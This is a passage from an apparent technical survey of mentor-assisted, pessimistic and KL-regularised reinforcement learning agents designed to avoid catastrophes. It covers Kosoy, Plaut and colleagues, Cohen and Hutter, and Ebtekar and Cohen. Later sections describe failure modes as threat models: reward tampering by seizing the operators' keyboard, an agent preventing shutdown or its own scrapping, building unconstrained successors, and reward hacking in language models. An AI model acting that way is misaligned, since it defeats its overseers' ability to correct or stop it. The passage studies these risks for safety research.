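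These conditions imply that the mentor in some sense knows the true environment, which Kosoy considers unrealistic for a human. But the Heaven or Hell problem shows that any guarantee requires at least some of this knowledge. Kosoy argues that designers can still expect an agent to do as well as their own knowledge allows. The post includes such a result for a mentor who is uncertain about the environment but has well-calibrated beliefs.

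*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) then weakened the requirements on the mentor to roughly the two conditions of the 2019 paper. In exchange, it required the environment to be a finite MDP with visible rewards, and the bound on total regret rose from order H^(2/3) to order H^(3/4). Kosoy expected the result to extend to a much larger class of environments, but not to all of them.

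That post also deals with corrupt states, such as one where the agent has tampered with its reward signal, in which neither the rewards nor the mentor's advice can be trusted. The agent keeps its regret bound if the mentor never enters a corrupt state from an uncorrupt one and avoiding corruption barely reduces long-run reward. Kosoy calls the condition on the mentor unrealistic for humans too, since it assumes that the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe.

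*New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions a variant that relaxes this assumption. In that variant, the agent can deal with some catastrophes that the mentor could not have handled alone.

### Two objections from Cohen

In a comment on the 2017 post, Cohen objected that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs. One proof assumes that every state is reachable from the start, on the grounds that unreachable states can be dropped. Cohen remarked that dropping them might leave only one state. No reply appears on the post.

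The objection seems to be mistaken, because reachability from the start doesn't imply that the agent can get back. The 2019 paper opens with a Heaven or Hell trap, which the agent can reach from the start but can't leave, so the proof would not drop it.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) is closer to a result that depends on dropping states. Its algorithm needs no mentor or prior knowledge. It addresses MDPs that are non-communicating because their designers included transient states or unreachable states, such as physically impossible combinations of speed and position.

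Cohen's other objection is stronger. In the forum discussion of the imitator, Cohen asked about a trap that the mentor enters with a probability of one in a billion. Kosoy confirmed that the 2019 theorem would not limit the agent's probability of entering such a trap, because the theorem requires the mentor's probability to be exactly zero. Kosoy thought it would be straightforward to allow unsafe actions with some probability δ far below ε, but had not worked out the details.

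The designers would also need to know δ and ε to get the best bound. The imitator's designers only have to guess the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, and they need no limit on how often the mentor acts unsafely. Kosoy said the stronger assumptions were needed because the agent was meant to perform nearly optimally even though its mentor doesn't, whereas an imitator only has to reproduce the mentor's behaviour.

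### Trial runs

A learner can also get outside help without a mentor who knows how to act. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner request rollouts, which are trial runs of a policy it specifies. In a large class of multichain MDPs, their algorithm has regret of order √T after T steps and requests only about log T steps of rollouts. In small grid worlds, it outperformed standard methods that explore without help.

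For the driver, a rollout would mean someone sending another car over the bridge or accurately simulating the crossing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) add in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to T.

### Avoiding catastrophe without seeing rewards

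In their own model, Plaut and colleagues first consider only survival, not ordinary reward. The payoff μ(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s doesn't cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs at all steps is the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe.

A small risk at every step fails this standard because the risks add up, as they do for a driver who keeps crossing the rotten bridge. The agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor, not just its average per step, must therefore go to zero as the horizon T grows. As in Kosoy's construction, the designers achieve this by setting the agent's parameters according to T, so an agent built for a longer horizon takes smaller risks from the start.

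The agent never observes the payoffs. Its only feedback is the mentor's action when the agent asks for help. Plaut and colleagues reason that in real life nobody sees the probability of a crash, only whether one happened.

To use an answer more than once, the agent has to transfer it to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that makes this possible local generalization. A list of n numbers describes each state, and ‖s − s′‖ is the ordinary distance between two such lists. If π is the mentor's policy, then for some constant L and all states s and s′,

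|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Both payoffs are for acting in s, one by taking the mentor's action there and the other by taking the action the mentor would take in s′.

Suppose the state is the depth of water over a ford, in centimetres, and L is 0.01. The mentor has driven through at a depth of 10 cm. At 12 cm, driving through is at most 2 percentage points riskier than whatever the mentor would do. At 60 cm, it could be up to 50 percentage points riskier, so the mentor's earlier answer is of little use.

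Whether local generalization holds depends on how the situation is described in numbers. For example, suppose the risk that a spot on an X-ray is cancerous jumps once the spot is wider than 3 mm. If the description is the width alone, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are close together but need different treatment, so local generalization may fail. A better description would place them far apart.

### Why some mentors are too complicated to learn from

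Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that, in the worst case, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one. An agent that cannot rule out the worst case must therefore either keep asking for help at a steady rate or accept that a catastrophe is almost certain in that case.

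In the proof, the state is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew at each step. This range has f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the section's edges but becomes slightly dangerous towards its middle, where the payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f). Since both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict the right action in the next.

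With L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that makes 1,000 queries can learn about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and if it is wrong half the time, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries and well below the number of steps. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could learn the right action in all of them. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would be so mild that the agent would survive with a probability of about 61 per cent or more. A suitable number of sections always exists when the number of queries is sublinear in the number of steps. Knowing L and the whole sequence of states in advance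 doesn't help the agent.

This worst case can occur only if the class of possible mentors includes every pattern of actions over any number of sections. Plaut and colleagues therefore restrict the mentor to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. They use two standard measures of simplicity. With two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary who picks the states can force on the best possible learner.

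Suppose the mentor crosses the ford whenever the water is below some fixed depth. The class of such policies has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can always choose a depth in the middle of the range where the learner is still unsure. The positive results require either finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension together with smoothness. Smoothness means that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution. In a smooth environment, as the range of uncertain depths narrows, the water depth can fall within it only rarely.

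### Ask in unfamiliar states

Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended the 2024 paper by asking whether an agent could keep both its regret and its queries sublinear in a single run through an MDP with traps, where it must earn reward as well as survive. Plaut and colleagues answered this open question in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026 with a proof that covers multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

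Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action in each state. It then looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If this state is within a distance ε, the present state counts as familiar, and the agent follows the proposal. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and remembers the answer. (This ε has nothing to do with Kosoy's.)

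A nearby state makes an action familiar only if the mentor took that action there. Suppose the threshold is 3 cm, and the mentor has driven through the ford at 10 cm and turned back at 14 cm. If the learned policy proposes driving through at 14.5 cm, the agent asks for help, because the nearest state where the mentor drove through is 4.5 cm away. The state at 14 cm is closer, but it does not count because the mentor turned back there.

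The agent also asks for help at random steps, including in familiar states, because the learning algorithm needs examples of the mentor's choices. These random queries improve the learned policy, and the queries in unfamiliar states limit the damage while that policy is still wrong.

### The three reductions

Plaut and colleagues proved their result by reducing each problem to an easier one. The following example uses a million steps, L = 1, and a state described by one number between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled water depth. The mentor crosses when the depth is below a threshold, which is one of 1,024 possible values. The class of possible mentor policies has Littlestone dimension 10, because a learner that sees every answer can halve the list of candidates with each mistake.

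A learner that sees the mentor's choice after every step therefore makes at most 10 mistakes. The agent instead asks at about k = 31,600 randomly chosen steps and gives the learner only those examples. On average, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes at these steps. Since the agent chooses the steps independently of its actions, they are a fair sample of all the steps, so the agent makes at most 10 · T/k, or about 316, mistakes overall. This is the first reduction, from learning with occasional answers to learning with an answer after every step.

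Plaut and colleagues add the familiarity rule with ε = 0.001, so the agent follows a proposal only if the mentor took the same action in some state less than 0.001 away. By local generalization, each mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, and the 316 mistakes add at most about 0.32. At a billion steps, there are more mistakes but the threshold is much smaller, and the bound falls to about 0.06. The rule requires extra queries, but their number is limited because the remembered states soon cover the range.

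The remaining step, from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, uses the same algorithm. The agent never sees payoffs, so they can't affect its actions, and the limit of 0.32 holds simultaneously for every payoff function with local generalization. One such function gives the probability that the car is still intact on day 500 if the agent takes a certain action now and the mentor drives from then on. As in the analysis of DAgger, delaying the handover from agent to mentor one step at a time turns the mentor's run into the agent's. The agent's total shortfall in this payoff is therefore the mentor's chance of an intact car on day 500 minus the agent's.

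The same argument works for any day and any set of states if the transition probabilities have local generalization. The agent's distribution over states is then within 0.32 of the mentor's at every step. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 0.32 per step by being in worse states than the mentor, which Plaut and colleagues call state-based regret. It also loses at most 316 in total by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, which they call action-based regret. Together, these losses are at most about 316,000 out of a possible million in this example, and at most about 6 per cent of the maximum over a billion steps.

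The general theorem bounds both the regret against the mentor's own run and the number of queries by order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state. This ignores logarithms and factors that depend on L, on the complexity of the class, on the smoothness of the environment and on the spread of the states.

Because the agent never sees rewards, the designers don't have to specify any. The same behaviour satisfies the bound for every possible reward function, including those that measure something nobody thought to specify. But the agent also can't tell when its mentor could earn more reward. On the two safe roads out of town, where Kosoy's agent learns to earn 0.9, this agent would at best learn to do what its mentor does. The theorem also covers only mentors that always take the same action in a given state.

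### The cost of many dimensions

Up to constants and the other factors, the theorem allows queries on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of all steps. The table shows how quickly this bound worsens as the number of dimensions rises.

| Dimensions, n | Share of steps with a query, T = 1 million | Share of steps with a query, T = 1 billion | Steps before the share falls to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 10⁸ |
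| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10⁴⁴ |

The average regret per step shrinks at the same rate, so with ten dimensions and a million steps, the agent may ask for help more than half the time and still lose half the available reward. Both fractions can be even higher when the input is a camera image, which has thousands of dimensions.

The exponent comes from having to cover the state space with remembered answers. If answers are spaced a tenth of the range apart, covering a line takes about ten of them, while covering a ten-dimensional cube takes about ten billion. Traps don't seem to be the main cause. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it applies to infinite-state MDPs in which every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded demonstrations could greatly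 reduce the number of queries, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering them.

Kosoy avoids this problem by assuming finitely many states, so the agent can eventually ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues write that Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the formula in Kosoy's theorem instead contains the number of hypotheses, which can grow exponentially with the number of states if the agent knows little about where actions lead. Kosoy's agent therefore needs a short list of possible worlds, while the agent of Plaut and colleagues needs a description of the state with very few dimensions.

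Such a description must also include everything that matters, because the theorem assumes that the agent fully observes the state. In a general environment, the state would have to be the whole history. The designers would then need to compress that history into a few numbers, so that histories with similar numbers require similar actions.

The agent doesn't need to know L or the description, but it must be able to measure exactly how far the present state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which machine learning doesn't yet have. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because one step takes too much computation. If a driver's measure of distance leaves out the condition of the timbers, a rotten bridge will look just like the sound ones the mentor has crossed, and the driver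 will cross it without asking for help.

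## Pessimistic reward learners that yield to a mentor

Two other agents maximise reward in general environments without Kosoy's list of finite worlds or the similarity measure that Plaut and colleagues use. Like Mentee, they leave exploration to a mentor, but they also treat anything new as a possible disaster. Their performance guarantees cover only performance from the current history onward, so they are weaker than a regret bound against the mentor's own run. Any guarantee against an early crash has to come from separate safety theorems.

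### The worst case among plausible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with one Bayes mixture over world models and another over possible mentor policies. At each step, the agent ranks the world models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The pessimistic value of a policy is the lowest value that any of these models gives it, and the agent plans to follow the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

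The limit β matters because, for any action, some conceivable model predicts disaster. Cohen and Hutter mention 2003 experiments in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Suppose the driver's main road gives a reward of 0.6 a day, and a new bridge has just opened. In one world model, with weight 0.90, the bridge is sound and leads to a reward of 0.9 a day. In another, with weight 0.08, it collapses at the first crossing and every later reward is 0. The remaining 0.02 belongs to less likely models. With β = 0.85, the driver considers only the first model and crosses. With β = 0.95, the driver considers both, so crossing has a pessimistic value of 0 and the driver stays on the main road. A Bayes-optimal driver would cross, because the expected value of crossing is at least 0.81.

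To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples one world model and one mentor policy from its posterior and computes the value of following that policy in that world. If this value exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent asks. Suppose the cautious driver gives even odds that the mentor uses the new bridge. If the driver samples a sound bridge and a mentor who crosses it, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the driver asks with probability 0.15. Averaged over all draws, the driver asks about 7 per cent of the time. Once the mentor has crossed safely, the model with the rotten bridge has no weight left, and the driver can use the bridge too.

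The agent is certain to ask the mentor when its best pessimistic value is 0. In the Heaven or Hell problem, this happens on the first morning for any β of at least one half, because each road yields no reward in one of the two equally likely worlds. Mentee, by contrast, could have taken either road without asking.

### Matching the mentor in the limit

Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for the environment and the mentor. They also assume that the true rewards stay above a fixed positive number, so that the best pessimistic value is 0 only finitely often. They prove that, with probability 1, the pessimistic policy's value is at least the mentor's minus a gap that shrinks to zero over time. The probability of asking the mentor also goes to zero.

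The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the mentor's policy beats the agent's by at least some fixed amount at infinitely many steps. The agent would then keep handing over control, and its leading models would come to predict the next k steps under the mentor correctly. If the mentor's advantage came within those k steps, the agent would foresee it and plan accordingly, so the advantage must come later, whatever the value of k. But when k is large, discounting leaves too little value after those steps to account for the advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, everything after the next 1,000 steps makes up less than 0.005 per cent of the value.

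As with Mentee, the result gives no rate. It also does not show that the number of queries is finite, although Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, described the number as finite in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*.

The agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. Cohen and Hutter proved that, however high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action on clearly more than half of all steps. Counting actions for long enough will therefore distinguish even a very pessimistic agent from its mentor, which answers a question Cohen and Hutter had raised.

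### Respecting precedent

The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. An event here is a set of histories that end with an action, such as all histories in which the driver has just steered into the river. With high probability, if such an event ever happens, the mentor, not the agent, takes the action that first makes it happen.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter alter the true environment so that every reward is 0 from the moment the car first enters the river. Until then, the true model and the altered one make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. As long as the agent considers the altered model, steering into the river has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or, if every option has a value of 0, asks the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of altered model to keep an agent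 in the garage forever.

The probability that the guarantee ever fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the altered model. If w is one in a million, the designers need β = 0.99999999 to limit the probability of failure to 1 per cent. The weight w is small if either the environment or the event is complicated. Cohen and Hutter suggest the same remedy as for the imitator, an initial period in which the mentor acts alone.

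The designers do not have to describe the river or even know it exists. They only need a class of world models large enough to include the altered one, such as all those a program can run within a certain time. The theorem then covers every event that a program can check quickly enough. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post with the same title as the paper, gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

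One corollary is that if a program can quickly check whether the mentor would ever take a given action, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. Another is that the agent probably never sees any benefit in a plan that includes an unprecedented event, because the plan's pessimistic value is 0 once the event happens.

The guarantee covers only the action that completes an event. Suppose the agent parks on a slope with a weak handbrake, and the car rolls into the river overnight. If the event is "the camera shows water and the driver does anything at all", every action the next morning completes it. The agent then hands control to the mentor, and the theorem holds even though the agent caused the accident. As michaelcohen points out in a post, "the agent takes an action that eventually causes the event" is also an event, but it may be too complicated for the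 theorem to cover.

### How much pessimism is useful

No theorem shows how much the agent surpasses a human mentor in a complicated environment. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to use any pattern that its observations make more than 99 per cent certain. They think people very often overlook such patterns.

Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism will discourage the agent from tampering with its rewards. Suppose a person enters the agent's rewards at a keyboard. One model that fits all past rewards predicts that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, while another predicts that it depends only on the number typed. Under the second model, seizing the keyboard would earn high reward. A Bayes-optimal agent would benefit from trying this to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little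 reward from it, since it would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter do not regard this as settled, and advise taking the concern about Bayes-optimal agents more seriously than the reassurance about pessimistic ones.

In the forum post, michaelcohen expected this kind of caution to require a much lower β than the theorem requires to guard against everyone's death. But he conceded that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Shah made a similar criticism in a comment, saying it wasn't clear that any method that ignores what people value can both rule out every catastrophe and remain useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

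The agent is also far too slow to run. One way to approximate it might be to have an adversary test each plan by searching for a simple world model that fits the past but predicts that the plan will go badly.

### Golden Handcuffs

Six years later, Ebtekar and Cohen designed a simpler agent around AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for all computable environments. AIXI's prior halves an environment's weight for each additional bit in the length of its program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent gets more reward on average across environments weighted this way.

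Ebtekar and Cohen have AIXI consider a reward of −L possible, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never receives −L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, it expects them to continue as long as it keeps to what is familiar. To the agent, a new course of action offers at most a small gain and might bring an enormous loss, so it is reluctant to try one. Designers could get the same effect by keeping the imagined range at 0 to 1 and squeezing all the true rewards into its top end, which for L = 99 would be between 0.99 and 1.

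Suppose L is 999, and the driver is 99.9 per cent sure that a new bridge is sound and leads to a reward of 0.9 a day. The driver assigns the remaining 0.1 per cent to a reward of −999 a day forever. Crossing has an expected value of 0.899 − 0.999 = −0.1 a day, so the driver stays on the main road, which gives a reward of 0.6 a day. If the worst reward were 0, crossing would be worth 0.899 a day.

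Ordinary expected value already makes the agent cautious, so it doesn't need a separate worst-case rule. It takes account of every model in proportion to the model's weight, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores any model outside its leading set.

Some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing output, so the agent must assign a value to the rewards that never arrive. Ebtekar and Cohen choose 0 for simplicity and expect other values, including −L, to work as well. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier work that interprets the probability of such a stop as a chance of death and finds suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. If the missing rewards count as −L, the agent never has a reason to prefer that its history end.

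### The algorithm

The agent has one or more trusted mentors, and each has a fixed probability of being chosen. At step t, Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a rollout, which is a spell of several steps in control, that mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest expected value it could achieve under its current beliefs. If this is −1 or lower, any mentor takes over for one step.
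3. Also when no rollout is under way, the agent starts one with probability η(t). It chooses a mentor at random, who then acts for H(t) steps.
4. If no mentor has control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The override in step 2 is for safety. If the agent assigns probability p to getting a reward of −L at every step from then on, and otherwise expects at most 1 per step, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This bound falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of such a loss is enough to bring in a mentor, unless the agent can avoid the risk by choosing a different action.

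The rollouts in step 3 are for learning. Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn from its mentor, but this agent hands over at random on a fixed schedule. The rollouts have to be long because a mentor's policy may take time to pay off. With a discount factor of γ, Ebtekar and Cohen set

η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ))

For γ = 0.99, H(t) is about 16.7 times ln t. Between two rollouts, the agent acts on its own for an average of (1 − η)/η steps, so the mentors' share of all steps is ηH/(1 − η + ηH).

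| Step t | Chance of starting a rollout | Mentor's steps per rollout | Agent's steps between rollouts | Mentors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 99 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 999 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 9,999 | 4% |

These figures do not include the safety overrides. The mentors' share goes to zero, as Ebtekar and Cohen say, but at one step per second the agent would take about 32,000 years to reach its trillionth step. The designers could schedule fewer rollouts, but the agent would then take longer to learn what its mentors can do. Halving the frequency of rollouts would quadruple one of the main terms in the regret bound.

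### Regret against the best mentor

At each step, let the gap be the value of the best mentor's policy minus the agent's value, both from the current history, or zero if the agent is ahead. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment, and let ε be the smallest probability with which the agent chooses any of the mentors in the comparison. If the true rewards are never negative, the expected sum of the squared gaps over the first T steps is at most

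T^(2/3) ln T / (4(1 − γ)) + 12(L + 1)² T^(1/3) / (1 − γ)² + 8L(L + 1)² ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)³ + 4(L + 2)² T^(2/3) ln(1/w) / ε² + 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3)

The first term is a limit on the number of steps the mentors spend on rollouts. The third allows for the safety overrides, and the fourth for the agent's uncertainty about what would happen under a mentor's policy. The fourth term also grows with the number of mentors. With ten equally likely mentors, ε is 0.1, so the term is 100 times as large as with a single mentor.

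Ebtekar and Cohen summarise the result as sublinear regret of order T^(2/3+ε) for any positive ε. More exactly, that is a limit on how many of the first T steps can have a gap above any fixed size. The limit on the plain sum of the gaps is weaker, at about T^(5/6), though still sublinear, because small gaps add little to a sum of squares. For example, a gap of 0.01 at every one of a trillion steps gives a sum of squares of 10⁸, which is T^(2/3), while the gaps themselves add up to 10¹⁰, which is T^(5/6).

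The safety overrides barely affect the rate, because their expected number over the agent's lifetime is at most L · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ). An override occurs only when the agent predicts a real chance of negative rewards in the near future. Whenever those rewards don't occur, the agent's predictions improve, and the total improvement is limited. The argument depends on discounting, because the agent's confidence about the next few hundred steps grows much faster than its confidence that rewards will never be negative, which may grow more slowly than any computable function.

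### Stopping complexity

The agent's protection against an early crash comes from a second theorem, which requires a measure of how new a situation is. Because no history repeats, the measure has to distinguish entering the river for the first time from taking the main road again.

Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the idea with directions to a driver on a long road. Specifying the number in "Take exit 1,000" takes about 10 bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is equally short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver can't recognise that exit when passing it.

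The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment. Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced the concept. A moment has low stopping complexity if a short rule picks it out, such as "the first time the camera shows water above the bonnet". Usually no such rule exists for an uneventful moment, so the program has to include the moment's step number or a long description of it.

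Andreev and colleagues show that fewer than 2ⁿ moments in any one history can have a stopping complexity below n bits. Even an infinite history therefore contains fewer than 1,024 moments with a stopping complexity below 10 bits.

### Why the agent is never the first

Ebtekar and Cohen mainly use a related quantity, the stopping probability M, which is the probability that a program written by tossing coins would halt at exactly the present moment. A moment with a stopping complexity of k bits has an M of at least 2⁻ᵏ. In their safety theorem, they show that, for some constant C, the agent hands control to a mentor whenever M is at least C/(L + 1). When the agent acts on its own, it chooses only actions that keep M below this level.

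The proof constructs a family of pessimistic models inside AIXI's mixture. Each model runs two programs in parallel. The first is any program that simulates an environment and fits the history so far. The second reads the history to determine when to halt. Until the second program halts, the model produces the same observations and rewards as the first program alone. After it halts, every reward is −L.

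If the second program halts for the first time now, the past contains no evidence against the combined model. The agent must therefore assign a probability of at least 2^(−i) · M to a reward of −L from now on, where i is the length of the fixed instructions for running the two programs together. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1) · 2^(−i) · M, which is −1 or lower if M is at least 2^(i+1)/(L + 1). If the instructions took 10 bits and the rule "the first time the camera shows water" took another 10, this probability would be at least 2^(−20), about one in a million, and an L of about 2.1 million would be enough to trigger the override.

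The same calculation applies just after an action. If an action would complete the rule, its expected value is at most −1. The agent may act only when some action has an expected value above −1, so when it acts, it chooses a different one.

A corollary applies this to events. Let K be the length of the shortest program that detects whether an event has just occurred. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is another constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. A larger L also protects against repetitions. With an L 1,000 times as large, the agent causes none of the first 36 occurrences, because a fairly short program can still detect "the 36th time the car enters the river".

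This improves in some ways on the 2020 guarantee. It holds for every history, not just with high probability, and L depends only on the complexity of the event. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the complexity of the environment matters too. If the weights halve with each bit, and the environment takes 1,000 bits and the event another 100, β has to be within about 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰ of 1 unless the mentor first acts alone for a while.

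In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent leaves the first choice to a mentor if L is large enough, because a program that halts at the beginning can be extremely short. But the handbrake problem remains. If the car rolls into the river overnight, the agent yields to a mentor in the morning, and the corollary still holds.

### The price of a large L

Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L that the guarantee requires. Because the regret bound contains L² and L³, extending the guarantee to events with longer descriptions soon makes the bound too large to be useful.

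Suppose γ is 0.99, there is one mentor, the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and L is 1,000. The largest term is then about 2.8 × 10⁹ · T^(2/3). Each gap is at most 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T, which takes about 2 × 10²⁸ steps. Doubling L multiplies this term by 4 and the required number of steps by 64. With L = 2¹⁰⁰, the bound becomes informative after about 10¹⁹¹ steps.

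The regret bound may be far too pessimistic about the agent, but at least some of the demand on the mentor is real. The corollary also applies to the trivial event "a step has just ended with an action", which occurs for the tth time at step t. The agent therefore cannot act on its own at step t unless t · (log₂(t + 1))² is greater than L · 2^(−K−C), where K is now the complexity of the trivial event. Until t is large enough, a mentor has to act at every step. The table shows how long this takes if L has the smallest value that the corollary allows for a dangerous event.

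| Extra bits needed to recognise the dangerous event, compared with the end of a step | Steps before the agent can first act alone |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 6,500 |
| 40 | about 1.2 billion |
| 100 | about 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

A hundred bits is the length of about twelve characters of ordinary text. A program that recognises the death of everyone from camera images would presumably be much longer, and an agent with a correspondingly large L would not act within any realistic lifetime. Intuitively, the delay arises because the agent needs to be sure that the next day's risk of disaster is below about one in L, and after n ordinary days it can hardly be sure that the risk is far below one in n.

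The designers could choose a smaller L and hope that the agent is also cautious about complicated dangers. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it gives only sufficient conditions for an override. Ebtekar and Cohen write that experiments will have to show whether the balance between performance and safety can suit real tasks.

### What the handcuffs do not hold

No computer can run the agent exactly, because AIXI's mixture is incomputable. Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that a program can check quickly would help, but the agent would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen see more hope in neural networks, since some recent research attributes their success to approximating the same kind of Bayesian prediction. They add that other researchers have already trained a neural network to be pessimistic, though in a different context. Neither possibility comes with a proof that the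 safety theorem would still hold for the approximation.

The agent also avoids good novelties. A first plunge into the river and a first cure for a disease may be equally easy to describe, and by the theorem the agent will cause neither before a mentor does. It therefore can't achieve anything that is beyond every mentor, provided that a short enough program can recognise the achievement. The agent can still improve on its mentors without setting such a precedent, for example by choosing the better of two familiar roads more often. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest adding more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

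The guarantee depends on how well the mentors act. As with the imitator on icy roads, a mentor may have to take over in a situation that they would have avoided but that the agent or another mentor created. If that mentor then drives into the river, the theorem still holds, but it no longer rules out the agent doing the same, because there is now a precedent.

The agent plans as if it will stay in control, although the algorithm may hand control to a mentor at any step. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an earlier proposed agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing, so that it has no reason to protect the switch. Such an agent could still learn that people would scrap it after pressing the switch, and try to prevent this. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the trigger for handing over control is inside the agent, and a mentor who takes over can redirect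 the agent or shut it down.

That remedy might fail if the agent had already built a successor without the same constraints, because a mentor who can override the agent may have no power over the successor. The theorem would prevent the agent from building the first successor only if a short program could recognise that it was doing so, and a new program that pursues its own rewards may be hard to distinguish from ordinary software.

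## Reward maximisation held close to an imitator

The pessimistic agents are too slow to run. Developers of language models use a method that needs much less computation to keep a reward maximiser close to familiar behaviour. They train an imitator first, then penalise the maximiser for departing from it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a 2025 conference paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, shows that this penalty can fail even if the imitator learned from completely trustworthy people. The problem arises when the imitator is a Bayes mixture, and Cohen and his colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help instead.

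### The penalty

A language model starts out as a predictor. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people have written, so the text it generates resembles theirs. They then apply reinforcement learning, with rewards from an automatic check or from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. Both kinds of reward contain errors, and a model that maximises reward alone may learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual safeguard, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is to have the model π maximise

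E[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward, π₀ is the base policy (the predictor, often after some further training on demonstrations) and λ is the strength of the penalty. In practice, each token incurs a penalty of about λ times the difference between its log-probabilities under π and π₀.

The policy that maximises this expression gives each output x a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π₀ as a prior and the reward as evidence. Training can make rare outputs common, but it can't produce outputs that are impossible under π₀. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a base model that produces bad outputs with probability ε and a reward that overrates them by γ. If ε is 0.001 and γ/λ is 10, about 96 per cent of outputs are bad after training, even though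 someone checking the reward on the base model's outputs would have found it right 999 times in 1,000.

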